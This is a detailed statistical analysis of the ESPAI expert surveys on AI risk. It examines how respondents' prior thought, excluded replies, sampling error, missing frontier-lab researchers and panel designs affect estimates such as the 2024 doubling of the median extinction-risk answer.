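The nearest thing to party identification in ESPAI is how much respondents say they have thought about the future of AI. The survey team asks respondents how much they have thought about when HLMI, or something similar, will arrive, and how much they have thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. An analyst who suspects that worried researchers are over-represented could weight on the answers. But a researcher's answer can change from "a little" to "a lot" in a year, with or without a change of opinion about risk.

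### What respondents say about themselves

The answer options for both questions range from "very little" to "a great deal". AI Impacts lists the example given with each option for the question about social impacts, and those examples are paraphrased here.

| Answer | Example given to respondents |
|---|---|
| Very little | Can't remember thinking about it |
| A little | It has come up in a few conversations |
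| A moderate amount | Reads about it now and again |
| A lot | Has thought enough to have their own views |
| A great deal | Has a particular interest in it |

In 2023, 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the arrival of HLMI, and 10.3% said the same about social impacts. Grace and colleagues take these low figures as evidence that people for whom the future of AI is an ideological issue did not make up a large share of the sample. AI Impacts uses the 10.3% as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who work professionally on reducing existential risk from AI, since such people would almost certainly report a particular interest in social impacts.

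The upper limit seems reasonable for that small community, but many more respondents had opinions on the subject. Grace and colleagues count 1,113 people who answered "a lot" or "a great deal" about social impacts and 621 who answered "a little" or "very little". If about 2,700 people answered the question, those groups were 41% and 23% of respondents. Roughly three in ten therefore chose "a lot", the answer for people who have thought enough to have their own views. An analyst who weights on prior thought has to decide where to divide the scale, and the high group is four times as large if it includes "a lot" as well as "a great deal".

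The question also covers more than catastrophe, so a researcher who has spent years studying automation and wages could truthfully answer "a great deal" without ever having considered extinction. In one passage, Grace and colleagues nevertheless describe the high group as people who had thought more about AI risks.

Their paper gives these shares only for 2023. Since the questions barely changed between waves, the anonymised 2022 responses may allow the same calculation for that wave. Measuring the trend in prior thought would require matching figures from 2016, 2022 and 2024. The 2023 shares alone can't show whether ChatGPT's arrival led more researchers to think about the subject.

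### How risk estimates differ by prior thought

Grace and colleagues compared respondents who had thought more with those who had thought less, without reweighting. These are the median answers in 2023.

| | Thought less | Thought more |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI's impact "extremely good" | 10% | 15% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 12% | 15% |
| "Extremely bad" | 5% | 5% |
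| Extinction or disempowerment, direct questions | 5% | 9% |

Respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities on the direct questions, but their median for "extremely good" was also higher, so prior thought is not simply a measure of worry.

The paper also reports the percentage of each group that gave an extreme outcome more than a 10% chance, and these figures conflict with the medians.

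| | Thought less | Thought more |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely good" above 10% | 68% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" above 10% | 34% | 71% |

If 71% of the people who had thought more put "extremely bad" above 10%, their median could not be 5%. The figures don't fit the overall result either. Across all respondents, 38%, or about 1,028 people, gave "extremely bad" at least 10%. The two groups in the table would account for 1,001 of them, leaving only 27 among the roughly 970 people with a moderate amount of prior thought. That is about 3%, which is hard to believe when the figure was 34% among people who had thought less and 71% among people who had thought more.

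Someone probably swapped the 41% and the 71%. If so, the figures for "extremely bad" would be 34% among those who had thought less and 41% among those who had thought more, and about 37% of the people in between would have given at least 10%. The figures for "extremely good" would be 68% and 71%. These numbers fit the medians and the total if "above 10%" should read "at least 10%". The swap is an inference from the arithmetic, and the raw data could confirm it.

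The gap also looks small in the medians on the direct questions. The people who had thought more had a median of 9%, so at most half of them gave 10% or higher. Across the three wordings combined, 46.5% of all respondents gave 10% or higher. If the people who had thought more were 41% of respondents, at least 44% of the others must have given 10% or higher, so the gap was at most about six points.

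The larger the gap between the two groups, the more weighting on prior thought can change the results. Moving ten in every hundred respondents from the low group to the high group would raise the share giving "extremely bad" at least 10% by 3.7 points with the figures as printed, or by 0.7 points with the two figures swapped back. Assuming the gap was about as small in 2022, a seven-point gap also couldn't explain the ten-point fall between 2022 and 2023, even if everyone had been in the high group in 2022 and in the low group in 2023.

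### The median among people who had thought little

AI Impacts instead uses the same question to look only at respondents who answered "a little" or "very little", reasoning that people who have barely considered a topic are unlikely to spend fifteen minutes on a survey because of it. These respondents are also less likely to know of the survey or its authors. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. AI Impacts concludes that people who are highly concerned about AI risk did not produce the 5% median.

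This is good evidence against the claim that AI safety enthusiasts drove the result, and a calculation from the published totals adds to it. If every one of the 10.3% of respondents who had thought "a great deal" gave "extremely bad" at least a 10% chance, the share among everyone else would still be (38 − 10.3) ÷ 0.897 = 31%. If such people were only 3% of the field but had been far more eager to reply, the corrected total would be 0.03 × 100 + 0.97 × 31 = 33%, instead of 38%.

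The comparison can't rule out selection among people who had thought little about AI risk. Researchers who find the subject silly may have thought little about it and also ignored the invitation, so they would be missing from the group that had thought little as well as from the full sample.

It is also unclear what a 5% answer means from someone new to the question, since people who rarely work with small probabilities may say 5% when they mean something far lower. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of unlikely events. In ESPAI, however, people with more practice at thinking about such risks gave higher figures, whereas one would expect lower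 figures from them if inexperience inflated the answers.

Grace and colleagues themselves raise a problem that weakens that reply. Thinking more about a topic presumably improves a person's predictions, but people may also think about AI because it already worries them. The higher figures could then reflect who chooses to think about the subject, and would be weak evidence of how thinking changes an estimate. The same uncertainty affects weighting, because if worry leads people to think more, holding prior thought constant between waves also removes some of the change in worry that the analyst wants to measure.

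### Self-rated familiarity with AI safety

The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, whose governance results appeared in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), includes respondents' ratings of their familiarity with AI safety, a related self-description. These ratings depend on what each respondent takes "AI safety" to mean, though familiarity seems more concrete than prior thought about AI risk.

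The term "AI safety" can cover very different work. ESPAI defines AI safety research as research aimed mainly at reducing the potential risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities. Its examples are making machine-learning algorithms easier to understand in order to improve safety, studying long-term existential risks, formally verifying AI systems, and policy research on public benefits. Someone who works on formal verification might count as very familiar with AI safety under this definition, but as unfamiliar if they associate the term only with extinction.

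In 2023 the survey team tested one change to the definition. A random half of the 1,329 respondents to a question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research saw an additional example, on measuring and reducing bias in AI models. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of the other half, and the standardised difference was 0.03, so the example evidently made little difference to support for the research.

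This does not show that familiarity ratings are equally stable. A researcher can favour more safety research under either definition but count as an insider under only one. By 2023, a researcher who trained chatbots to refuse harmful requests might well have called that safety work. If the same researcher had been thinking of long-term risk when rating their familiarity in 2019, their later rating could be higher even if their knowledge and beliefs had not changed.

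Grace and colleagues report that the share of respondents who wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. An analyst could estimate how much of this increase came from researchers becoming more familiar with the field by weighting each wave to the same level of self-rated familiarity, but only if the rating meant the same thing in every wave.

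The examples attached to ESPAI's prior-thought answers offer some protection against such drift, because they describe experiences rather than a field. But those experiences became more common. After ChatGPT, a researcher could hardly avoid occasionally reading about smarter-than-human machines, so someone could move up to "a moderate amount" just by following the news.

### One shift with several possible causes

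In the 2023 wave, 10.3% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about social impacts, and 38% gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance. The following example uses those two figures, and everything else in it is invented. As before, "worried" researchers are those who give that outcome at least a 10% chance.

Suppose that 55% of the people who have thought a great deal about AI risk are worried, compared with 36% of everyone else. The overall share who are worried is 0.103 × 55 + 0.897 × 36 = 38.0%. In the next wave, 25% of respondents say they have thought a great deal about AI risk. The analyst post-stratifies this wave to the old shares of 10.3% and 89.7%, hoping to learn whether researchers have changed their minds.

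In this example, 196 new researchers join the field for every 1,000 already in it. All of the newcomers have thought a great deal about AI risk, and 55% of them are worried. The overall share of researchers who are worried rises from 38.0% to 0.25 × 55 + 0.75 × 36 = 40.8%, although no existing researcher has changed their mind. Reweighting correctly restores 38.0% for measuring changes of mind, but the raw 40.8% is the right figure for what the enlarged field believes. If the newcomers had been in the field all along and had only become more willing to reply, 38.0% would be right for both purposes.

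**Persuasion.** The same 1,000 researchers answer both waves, and 147 of them start thinking a great deal about AI's impacts between the two. Among those 147, the number who are worried rises from 53 (36%) to 81 (55%), which raises the worried share of the whole sample from 38.0% to 40.8%. Reweighting brings that share back to 38.0% and so erases a real change of opinion.

**Relabelling.** The same 1,000 people answer both waves and nobody changes their estimate, but 147 of them now describe their earlier thinking as "a great deal". Of these 147, 53 are worried, as before. The "great deal" group now has 57 + 53 = 110 worried people out of 250, or 43.8% using unrounded counts. The total stays at 38.0%, but reweighting to the first wave's shares produces a false fall to 0.103 × 43.8 + 0.897 × 36 = 36.8%.

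The false fall is larger if worried people are more likely to relabel themselves. Suppose 81 of the 147 who relabel themselves were already worried in the first wave. The share worried would stay at 55% in the high group but drop from 36% to 32.3% among the rest, because many of their worried members had left. Reweighting would then give 34.6%. An analyst who followed only people with little prior thought, to avoid the influence of enthusiasts, would also find a false fall in concern.

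| Cause | Worried, a great deal of thought | Worried, everyone else | Raw total | Reweighted total | Worried among the original researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 55% | 36% | 40.8% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| Persuasion | 55% | 36% | 40.8% | 38.0% | 40.8% |
| Relabelling at random | 43.8% | 36% | 38.0% | 36.8% | 38.0% |
| Relabelling by the worried | 55% | 32.3% | 38.0% | 34.6% | 38.0% |

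Reweighting matches the last column only for newcomers. The invented 19-point gap is also wider than the 2023 results suggest, although the example uses a smaller and more committed group. A narrower gap would proportionally reduce all the errors and any benefit from weighting.

### Why two cross-sections can't identify the cause

In the example, newcomers and persuasion produce identical survey results. The high group is 25% of respondents in both cases, and the percentages worried are 55% and 36%. A larger sample would make those three numbers more precise, but they would still fit either explanation or any mixture of the two.

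Relabelling leaves a different pattern, but other changes can produce that pattern too. If the high group's figure falls from 55% to 43.8%, some of its members may have relabelled themselves. Or newcomers may have enlarged the group, with both old and new members now less worried than the group used to be. In that case, the original researchers' total would really have fallen to 36.8%, and the reweighted result would be correct.

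Sampling noise makes the pattern harder to see. With 1,000 respondents in each wave, the high group would have 103 members in the first and 250 in the second. The 95% margin of error would be about 11 points for the high group's drop from 55% to 43.8%, and about 4 points for the total's rise from 38.0% to 40.8%.

More respondents don't solve the problem, because two cross-sections leave too many unknowns. Each wave sorts people into four types, according to whether they have thought a great deal about AI risk and whether they are worried. Between waves, people of each type can keep their type, switch to any of the other three or leave, and new people can join as any type. That makes 16 possible paths for those who stay, four for those who leave and four for those who join, or 24 in all. Two cross-sections supply at most eight totals, one for each type in each wave, and many different combinations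 of numbers of people on the 24 paths fit those totals equally well.

### Questions and records that could separate the causes

The most useful addition would be a reliable date of entry into the field. An analyst could then limit the second wave to people who were already researchers during the first. In the example, their answers would differ depending on the cause of the change.

| Cause | Original researchers who report a great deal of thought | Original researchers who are worried |
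|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 10.3% | 38.0% |
| Persuasion | 25% | 40.8% |
| Relabelling | 25% | 38.0% |

ESPAI already asks respondents how long they have worked in their area of AI. Grace and colleagues report a median of five years, so most 2023 respondents had probably started before the 2022 wave. Comparing only these respondents with the 2022 respondents would exclude most newcomers. Because people change areas within AI, the year of a respondent's first AI publication would be a better way to identify newcomers. The comparison also assumes that the people who left the field had typical views.

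Entry dates can't distinguish persuasion from a change in who replies. If researchers who had always thought a great deal about AI became more willing to answer, the figures for established researchers in the sample would be 25% and 40.8%, just as they would if researchers had been persuaded. Publication records could help because they exist for everyone on the invitation list. The team could record which invitees had written about AI risk before the first wave. If those people's share of respondents rose while their share of the list stayed the same, they had become more likely to reply. Their share of the list would also give the team a reference share for weighting, which neither prior thought nor party identification has.

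Such records would miss researchers who think about risk but never publish on it. Surveys could identify some of them with more specific questions, such as whether they had read a paper on AI risk in the past year or attended a workshop on it. These answers should drift less than a respondent's overall judgement of having thought about risk "a lot", although reading habits can still change without any change in estimates.

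The team could detect relabelling by describing a few fictional researchers and asking respondents how much thought each one had given to AI's social impacts. One might have read three articles and discussed the subject twice with colleagues. If respondents rated the same description "a moderate amount" in one wave and "a lot" in the next, their use of the scale would have changed. These descriptions, which survey researchers call anchoring vignettes, work only if people judge the fictional researchers by the same standard they apply to themselves. When the team rewords a question, it can also give the old and new versions to random halves of one wave's respondents, as it did with the example about bias.

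A cheaper option would be for the team to ask respondents directly whether their estimate of catastrophic risk had risen, fallen or stayed the same over the past two years, and how much they had thought about the subject two years earlier. But people often remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were, so respondents who had changed their minds might report that they hadn't. Pollsters avoid this problem by weighting on a trait they recorded earlier, but a fresh sample has no earlier answers to use. Only re-interviews with the same researchers would record directly whether their estimates, their self-descriptions or both had changed.

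## The 2024 wave and the doubling of the median risk estimate

ESPAI's latest wave, from December 2024, again surveyed a new sample of researchers. The median answer to the general direct question about extinction or disempowerment doubled from 5% to 10%, but the share of researchers answering at least 10% rose by only four or five percentage points, from below half to above half.

The results were also already 21 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026. Portfolio presents them alongside that month's warnings from people inside AI companies, which makes the survey answers look more recent than they are.

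### Results of the 2024 wave

The survey team drew on the same six venues as in 2023, so added venues don't complicate this comparison as they do the one between 2022 and 2023. In the table below, the 2024 figures and the 2023 figure of 5% for "much slower" come from Portfolio. Most of the 2023 figures come from Grace and colleagues. The 46.5% is a calculated average of the shares for the three direct wordings (47%, 51% and 41%), weighted by the number of answers to each.

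| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General wording, median | 5% | 10% |
| General wording, mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Three direct wordings combined, number of answers | 2,637 | 1,489 |
| Three direct wordings combined, at least 10% | 46.5% | 51% |
| 50% chance of HLMI (all tasks) | 2047 | 2042 |
| 50% chance for all occupations | 2116 | 2098 |
| Want more AI safety research | 70% | 72% |
| Prefer "much slower" AI progress | 5% | 9% |

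*Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, gives the same median and number of answers and rounds the mean to 18%. The two press accounts describe the same results, so their agreement mainly helps rule out copying errors.

On the direct questions, 26% of respondents gave at least a 25% chance, and the mean across the three wordings was 18.2%. According to Portfolio, 83% of respondents thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. When asked about the pace of AI development over the next five years, 34% preferred faster progress, 34% preferred slower, and 29% favoured the current speed.

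Portfolio doesn't report the 2024 answers to the five-outcome question, so it's unclear whether the mean for "extremely bad" has risen again after its fall between 2022 and 2023. It also doesn't mention weights, but the headline results of the earlier waves were unweighted, so the 2024 figures probably are too.

### The 472 excluded replies

The team received 2,052 replies and discarded 472 of them (23%) because they came from people it had invited by mistake. Neither Portfolio nor AI Impacts' announcement of the results explains how the mistake arose, how the team identified these people or whether their answers differed from the rest.

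The damage depends on the type of mistake. If the invitation list included authors from the wrong year, the 472 were AI researchers much like the others, and the mistake did little harm beyond some wasted payments. But if the team had matched authors' names to the email addresses of other people with the same names, the real authors would have received no invitation, and removing the strangers' answers would not correct that omission. Authors with common names would be missing most often, and they might differ from other researchers in region and therefore in their views.

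Whether the team could calculate a response rate for the people it meant to invite also depends on how it identified the 472. Publication records would reveal mistaken invitations among nonrespondents as well as respondents, while respondents' own reports that they hadn't published at the venues would reveal only those among respondents. The published 10% includes the mistaken invitations in both the replies and the addresses. If people invited by mistake were half as likely to reply as the intended authors, the intended authors' response rate would be 12.7%, a modest decline from 13.8% in 2023. If they were twice as likely, it would be 9.1%.

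The exclusions could also have affected the headline. Suppose the 472 had answered like the 2023 respondents, with 46.5% of them giving at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. Had the team kept them, the share among all 2,052 people would have been

(0.51 × 1,580 + 0.465 × 472) ÷ 2,052 = 49.97%

This is just under half, so the median would have stayed below 10%. The team was right to exclude people outside its target population, whatever they answered, but a median that depends on that exclusion is weak evidence that opinion changed.

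A similar undetected mistake in 2023 could distort the comparison with 2024. Suppose that 23% of the 2023 respondents were also included by mistake, and that their share giving at least 10% was ten points lower than everyone else's. Without them, the 2023 figure would have been 48.8%, and the rise to 51% would be about half as large. There is no evidence that this happened, but the team could check by applying its 2024 procedure to the 2023 list.

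### Why the median doubled

On the five-outcome question in 2023, about 20% of respondents gave "extremely bad" a chance from 5% up to just under 10%, and most of them presumably said exactly 5%. With so many identical answers, the median stays at 5% until half of all answers are higher. The AI Impacts FAQ considers the possibility that the least concerned people dropped out of the 2023 survey or skipped the extinction questions. In the worst case it describes, the true median would be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is also 5%, so even a sizeable error of this kind would not have changed the median. The median was much more sensitive to errors in the other direction, because answers of 10% and above began at about the 53rd percentile. If four in every hundred respondents had said 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled while the mean rose by only 0.2 percentage points.

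Whether a small shift doubles the median also depends on the question. The next table adds an illustrative 4.5 percentage points to the 2023 share of respondents who answered at least 10% on each of ESPAI's four risk questions.

| Question | At least 10%, 2023 | Median, 2023 | At least 10% after the rise | Median after the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five outcomes, "extremely bad" | 38% | 5% | 42.5% | 5% |
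| Direct, general wording | 47% | 5% | 51.5% | 10% |
| Direct, loss of control | 51% | 10% | 55.5% | 10% or slightly more |
| Direct, within 100 years | 41% | 5% | 45.5% | 5% |

The same shift in opinion would double the median on the general wording but barely change the medians on the other three questions. A reader who saw only the five-outcome question would conclude that opinion had not changed. The general wording attracts the most attention because it is the simplest to quote, and in 2023 its median was also the closest to jumping.

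A rough calculation can estimate how much the median would have moved if people didn't round their answers. It assumes that researchers' underlying estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the same spread in both waves. It also assumes that people who say 10% have a number above 7.5% in mind, and people who say 25% have one above 22.5%, the midpoints between those answers and the next lower round numbers. The 2024 shares answering at least 10% and at least 25%, which were 51% and 26%, then determine the spread. The underlying median comes out at about 6.5% in 2023 and 7.8% in 2024, a rise of about a fifth. Using 10% and 25% as the cut-offs gives a rise of about a sixth. The bell curve is only a convenience, so the exact medians shouldn't be taken literally, but both rises are far smaller than a doubling.

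The mean on the general wording rose by about an eighth, which is closer to this estimate, although a few very high answers could have caused the rise. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90% of researchers' answers in the 2023 survey ran from 0% to 70%. With answers this spread out, a 2.1-point rise in the mean could come from everyone's estimate rising by 2.1 points, or from three in every hundred respondents moving from 5% to 75%. The share of respondents who answered at least 25% could help distinguish these cases, if both waves report it.

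### Whether chance could explain the rise

Sampling error is easiest to assess for the share giving at least 10%. If both waves were simple random samples, the standard error of the difference for the three wordings combined would be

√(0.465 × 0.535 ÷ 2,637 + 0.51 × 0.49 ÷ 1,489) = 1.6 points

The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 3.2 points, so the interval for the 4.5-point rise is about 1.3 to 7.7 points. If nothing had changed, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Because the published shares are rounded, the actual rise could be as small as 3.5 points, still slightly more than the margin.

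Combining the wordings would cause an error if the team had assigned them in different proportions in each wave. In 2023, half of the answers were to the general wording and a quarter to each of the other two. If the 2024 team had divided respondents equally among the three, the comparable 2023 figure would be 46.3%, so any error from combining them would be small.

The general wording alone, which supplied the headline, gives much weaker evidence. If half of the 1,489 answers in 2024 were to this wording, as in 2023, about 745 people answered it. The median of 10% means that at least half of them gave 10% or more, compared with 47% in 2023. That is a rise of at least three points, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points. If the true share had stayed at 47%, about one in twenty samples of this size would still have had a median of 10% by chance.

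The rise in the mean for the general wording is of borderline statistical significance. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* gives the standard deviation of the 2023 answers as 23 points. With the same spread in 2024 and 745 answers, the margin of error for the difference in means is 2.1 points, the same size as the rise.

So the doubled median on the general wording could be due to chance, but the smaller rise across all three wordings probably isn't. Respondents in 2024 seem to have been somewhat more worried than those in 2023. However, these margins account only for random sampling variation, not for differences in how well the two groups represent the field.

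Dropout can't explain the rise. Across the combined wordings, 95% of the analysed respondents answered in 2023 and 94% in 2024. If everyone who didn't answer had given less than 10%, the share giving at least 10% would still have risen four points, from 44.1% to 48.1%.

### How far the mix would have to shift

To produce a rise of 4.5 points without any change within groups, the mix of respondents would have to shift as follows.

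| Gap between two groups in the share giving at least 10% | Fraction of the sample that would have to shift |
|---|---|
| 6 points | 75 points |
| 10 points | 45 points |
| 15 points | 30 points |
| 22 points | 20 points |
| 30 points | 15 points |

About 41% of respondents in 2023 had thought a lot about AI's social impacts, and the medians from that year imply that their risk estimates differed from everyone else's by at most about six points. If that gap stayed the same, the overall figure would have risen by only 3.5 points even if the group had grown to 100% of respondents, so a change in prior thought can't explain the rise in the median.

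Region is a stronger candidate, because respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia had a higher median on the extinction questions in 2023. Suppose they were 39% of respondents, as in the paper's comparison of timelines. If 60% of them and 38% of everyone else gave at least 10%, the total would match the 46.5% for 2023. To produce the 2024 figure, the Asian graduates' share would then have to rise from 39% to about 59% in fourteen months. A shift that large is unlikely when the venues stayed the same, and it would be obvious in the respondents' demographic answers. Reweighting would also handle it well, since region is stable and the team can look it up for everyone on the list.

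A smaller group with much stronger views would be harder to rule out. If the 2024 sample had the same mix of respondents as in 2023, plus extra people who all gave at least 10%, the extra people would need to make up only 8.4% of the sample, or about 133 of the 1,580, to double the median. If their answers averaged 41%, they would also account for the whole rise in the mean on the general wording. AI safety researchers who are keen to take part could fit that description.

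This explanation can be tested, because most such people would say they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Adding 133 enthusiasts would raise the share who say so from 10.3%, as in 2023, to about 18%. The explanation fails if the 2024 figure is still close to 10%. A figure of about 18% would be consistent with the explanation, but also with the possibility that more researchers became interested in the subject and then more worried.

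Demographic shifts are therefore a poor explanation for the rise, but selection on opinion is still a serious one. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more became only about 20% more likely to reply, relative to everyone else, their share of respondents would rise from 46.5% to 51% without anyone changing their mind.

The other results are consistent with a real change. Respondents expected HLMI to arrive five years earlier than respondents in 2023 did, and the share preferring "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9%. But each wave used one sample for all the questions, so a change in who replied could have shifted several answers at once. The agreement between questions is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each question had its own sample.

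### Researchers missing from the invitation list

Portfolio suggests that the list misses many researchers at frontier companies, which build the most advanced AI systems, because these companies publish less at the six venues than they used to. This is plausible, but the paper gives no publication counts to support it. Papers list their authors' affiliations, so anyone could calculate the share of authors at the six venues who worked for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in each year that supplied an invitation list. A falling share wouldn't establish the problem, because the conferences could have grown faster than the companies. A better measure would be the proportion of each company's researchers who appear on the list, but calculating it requires the number of researchers at each company, which companies don't routinely publish.

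A hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers shows how such a decline could affect a survey. Frontier companies employ 100 of them, of whom 65 would give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Among the other 900, 405 (45%) would. The true share across the field is therefore 47%, and it is the same in both waves. Everyone outside the companies publishes at the listed venues, and everyone invited replies. In the first wave, 60 of the company researchers publish at those venues, but only 20 do in the second.

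If the company researchers who still publish have the same views as their colleagues, the share of worried respondents is 46.3% in the first wave and 45.4% in the second, a fall of just under one point even though nobody has changed their mind. An analyst who knows the true size of the company group can correct this by post-stratifying. The 20 company researchers in the second wave then count as 100 people, 65 of them worried, and the total returns to 47%.

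The correction works only because the example assumes that the 20 are typical. In practice, researchers who still publish may work on different problems from those who build the companies' most advanced models, and may have different views. If only eight of the 20 are worried, the raw result is 44.9%. Weighting the 20 to count as 100 people gives 44.5%, which is further from the truth. Weighting can only multiply the answers of the 20, because the data don't include the opinions of the other 80.

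Reweighting is also harder if few respondents worked at frontier companies. If 2% of the 1,580 did, that would be about 32 people, and the margin of error on the share of them who put the risk at 10% or more would be about 17 percentage points either way. Weighting them up to 10% of the total would reduce the effective sample size from 1,580 to about 1,190.

The missing researchers probably affect the change between 2023 and 2024 less than they affect the level of concern in either year. In the invented field, the list lost 40 company researchers in a single interval, and the result moved by less than a point. Losing them also wouldn't explain the rise if people at frontier companies are more worried than others, because it would lower the survey's figure.

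It isn't clear that people who have worked at leading AI companies are more worried than the survey respondents. SMARTmania's article describes video interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published with twelve current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at roughly 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says it is at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. Nanda's minimum equals the 2024 survey's median, although the survey's question also covers disempowerment. Irving's estimate is within the range given by the middle 90% of the 2023 respondents.

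The interviews can't substitute for the missing part of the sample. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, and those who agreed were mainly people who wanted to share their views. Palisade acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented, and it had published only 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded. Adding these answers to ESPAI's would replace a gap in the invitation list with participation bias of unknown size. It would be better to compile a separate list of company researchers from sources such as the author lists of technical reports, then invite all of them or a random sample with the same vague message that ESPAI uses.

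## Asking the same researchers again

When each panel member's new answer is compared with their old one, any difference can't be due to newcomers or changes to the invitation list. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found only one group of AI experts that had been surveyed repeatedly before their panel began in 2025. These were people who answered ESPAI in 2016 and replied again in 2019 or 2022.

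### What a panel gains and loses

Suppose 500 researchers answer both waves of an invented survey. In wave 1, 200 of them (40%) put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more. By wave 2, 60 people have moved up to at least 10% and 40 have dropped below it, which leaves 220 (44%). Two separate samples would show only the four-point rise, but the panel also shows that one person in five crossed the 10% threshold.

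The panel measures the rise more precisely as well, because people who stay on the same side of the line add no noise to it. With 12% moving up and 8% moving down, the standard error of the change is

√((0.12 + 0.08 − 0.04²) ÷ 500) = 2.0 points

The 95% margin of error is 3.9 points, compared with 6.1 points for two separate samples of 500.

Dropout can distort the result. Suppose wave 1 had 1,000 respondents, and 30% of the 500 who later dropped out were worried, compared with 40% of the 500 who stayed. The wave 1 total was then 35%. Comparing it with the 44% from wave 2 gives a rise of nine points, but five of those come from losing the less worried half.

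Unlike a fresh sample, a panel includes earlier answers from people who later dropped out. The analyst can therefore weight the 500 who stayed so that 35% of them were worried in wave 1, as in the full panel of 1,000. Their weighted wave 2 figure is 41%, a rise of six points instead of four, because the weighting gives more influence to people who started out unworried and so could become worried. This estimate is right for all 1,000 if, among people who gave the same answer in wave 1, those who left changed their minds at the same rate as those who stayed. It fails if people left because they had changed their minds, for instance after deciding that the subject was silly.

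Repeated questioning can also change people's answers. A survey about AI risk may prompt respondents to read about the subject, which would make them less typical of researchers who haven't been surveyed. In slides for a seminar on survey methods, Dutwin and Bilgen (2023) warn that panels may have their own effects and non-response patterns.

Members change for other reasons too. *Panels They Are a-Changin’*, by the American survey company SSRS, points out that the people who stay in a panel have changed since they joined. A doctoral student, for example, may take a job at an AI company. If the analyst weights on members' current jobs, some of the change in this person's views may look like a change in the panel's composition. The analyst can avoid this by weighting on the job recorded at the start, as the Xbox study did with party identification.

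Finally, a panel ages while the field gains new people. The 2016 ESPAI team invited 1,634 authors from the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences. By 2018 the same two conferences had 2,652 authors. Even if every 2015 author had published there again, at least 38% of the 2018 authors would have been missing from the earlier list. Reweighting the 2016 respondents cannot supply those newcomers' opinions.

### The 2019 follow-up

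The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, described in *Forecasting AI Progress*, combined a fresh sample with a small panel.

| | New conference authors | Respondents from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 2,652 | 352 |
| Replies | 524 (20%) | 84 (24%) |
| People in the HLMI analysis | 289 | 49 |
| Machine intelligence, as defined in 2019 | Almost all tasks | Every task |
| 50% date in 2016 | 2058 (all 2016 respondents) | 2062 |
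| 50% date in 2019 | 2060 | 2076 |

The 2016 date for all respondents is 2058 here but 2061 in ESPAI's own papers, because Zhang's team combined the answers differently. Like ESPAI, the team fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, but it then took the median of each of the curve's two parameters instead of averaging the curves.

The team did not weight either sample to match its invitation list. It compared respondents with non-respondents and found, for example, that 80% of the new authors who replied worked in academia, against 68% of a sample of those who didn't.

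The 49 people in the panel were only 14% of the original 352, and their 50% date in 2016 was four years later than the date for all respondents. One possible reason is that only 14% of the people who replied again had an undergraduate degree from Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't, and researchers with Asian degrees tended to expect HLMI sooner. Comparing the 2058 date for everyone in 2016 with the panel's 2076 would give a delay of 18 years, four of which come from dropout.

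AI Impacts considers much of the 2019 survey hard to compare with its own waves because the wording changed. In the discussion below *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), a member of Zhang's team replied that the re-contacted people had received exactly the same questions as in 2016, and Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts agreed that the matched answers were comparable. The HLMI question was the same, but according to the paper, some questions about narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, asked for probabilities within 10, 20 and 50 years in 2016 and within 1, 5 and 10 years in 2019.

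### Did the panel's date really move by 14 years?

The paper describes the panel's shift from 2062 to 2076 as not statistically significant, and its supplementary tables support this. The team tested whether the whole forecast curve had moved, not just the 50% date. Its two main tests gave p-values of 0.10 and 0.11, so a gap this large between the curves would arise by chance about one time in ten if nothing had changed.

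With only 49 people, however, the tests could easily have missed a real delay. The paper gives no confidence interval for the 14-year delay. If a p-value of 0.10 applied to the 50% date itself, a rough 95% interval would run from three years earlier to 31 years later. That range includes both zero and a delay twice as long as the one reported.

The result also depends heavily on the question's format. As in ESPAI, some people (27 of the 49) answered in years and the others in probabilities, and each person had the same format both times.

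| Format | Question | Median, 2016 | Median, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in years (27 people) | Wait for a 10% chance | 17 years | 20 years |
| | Wait for a 50% chance | 47 years | 40 years |
| | Wait for a 90% chance | 97 years | 100 years |
| Answers in probabilities (22 people) | Chance within 10 years | 2% | 1% |
| | Chance within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
| | Chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% |

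Among the people who answered in years, the median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell by seven years. About three of those years had simply passed between the surveys, so the expected date moved about four years earlier. The delay therefore comes mostly from the 22 people who answered in probabilities. Their median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell by more than half, even though the 40-year period ended three years later in the 2019 survey.

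Tested separately, the answers given as probabilities had a p-value of 0.026 and the answers given as years had one of 0.86. Running two tests makes a chance result more likely, and the usual correction for this raises the first p-value to 0.051, just above the conventional significance threshold of 0.05.

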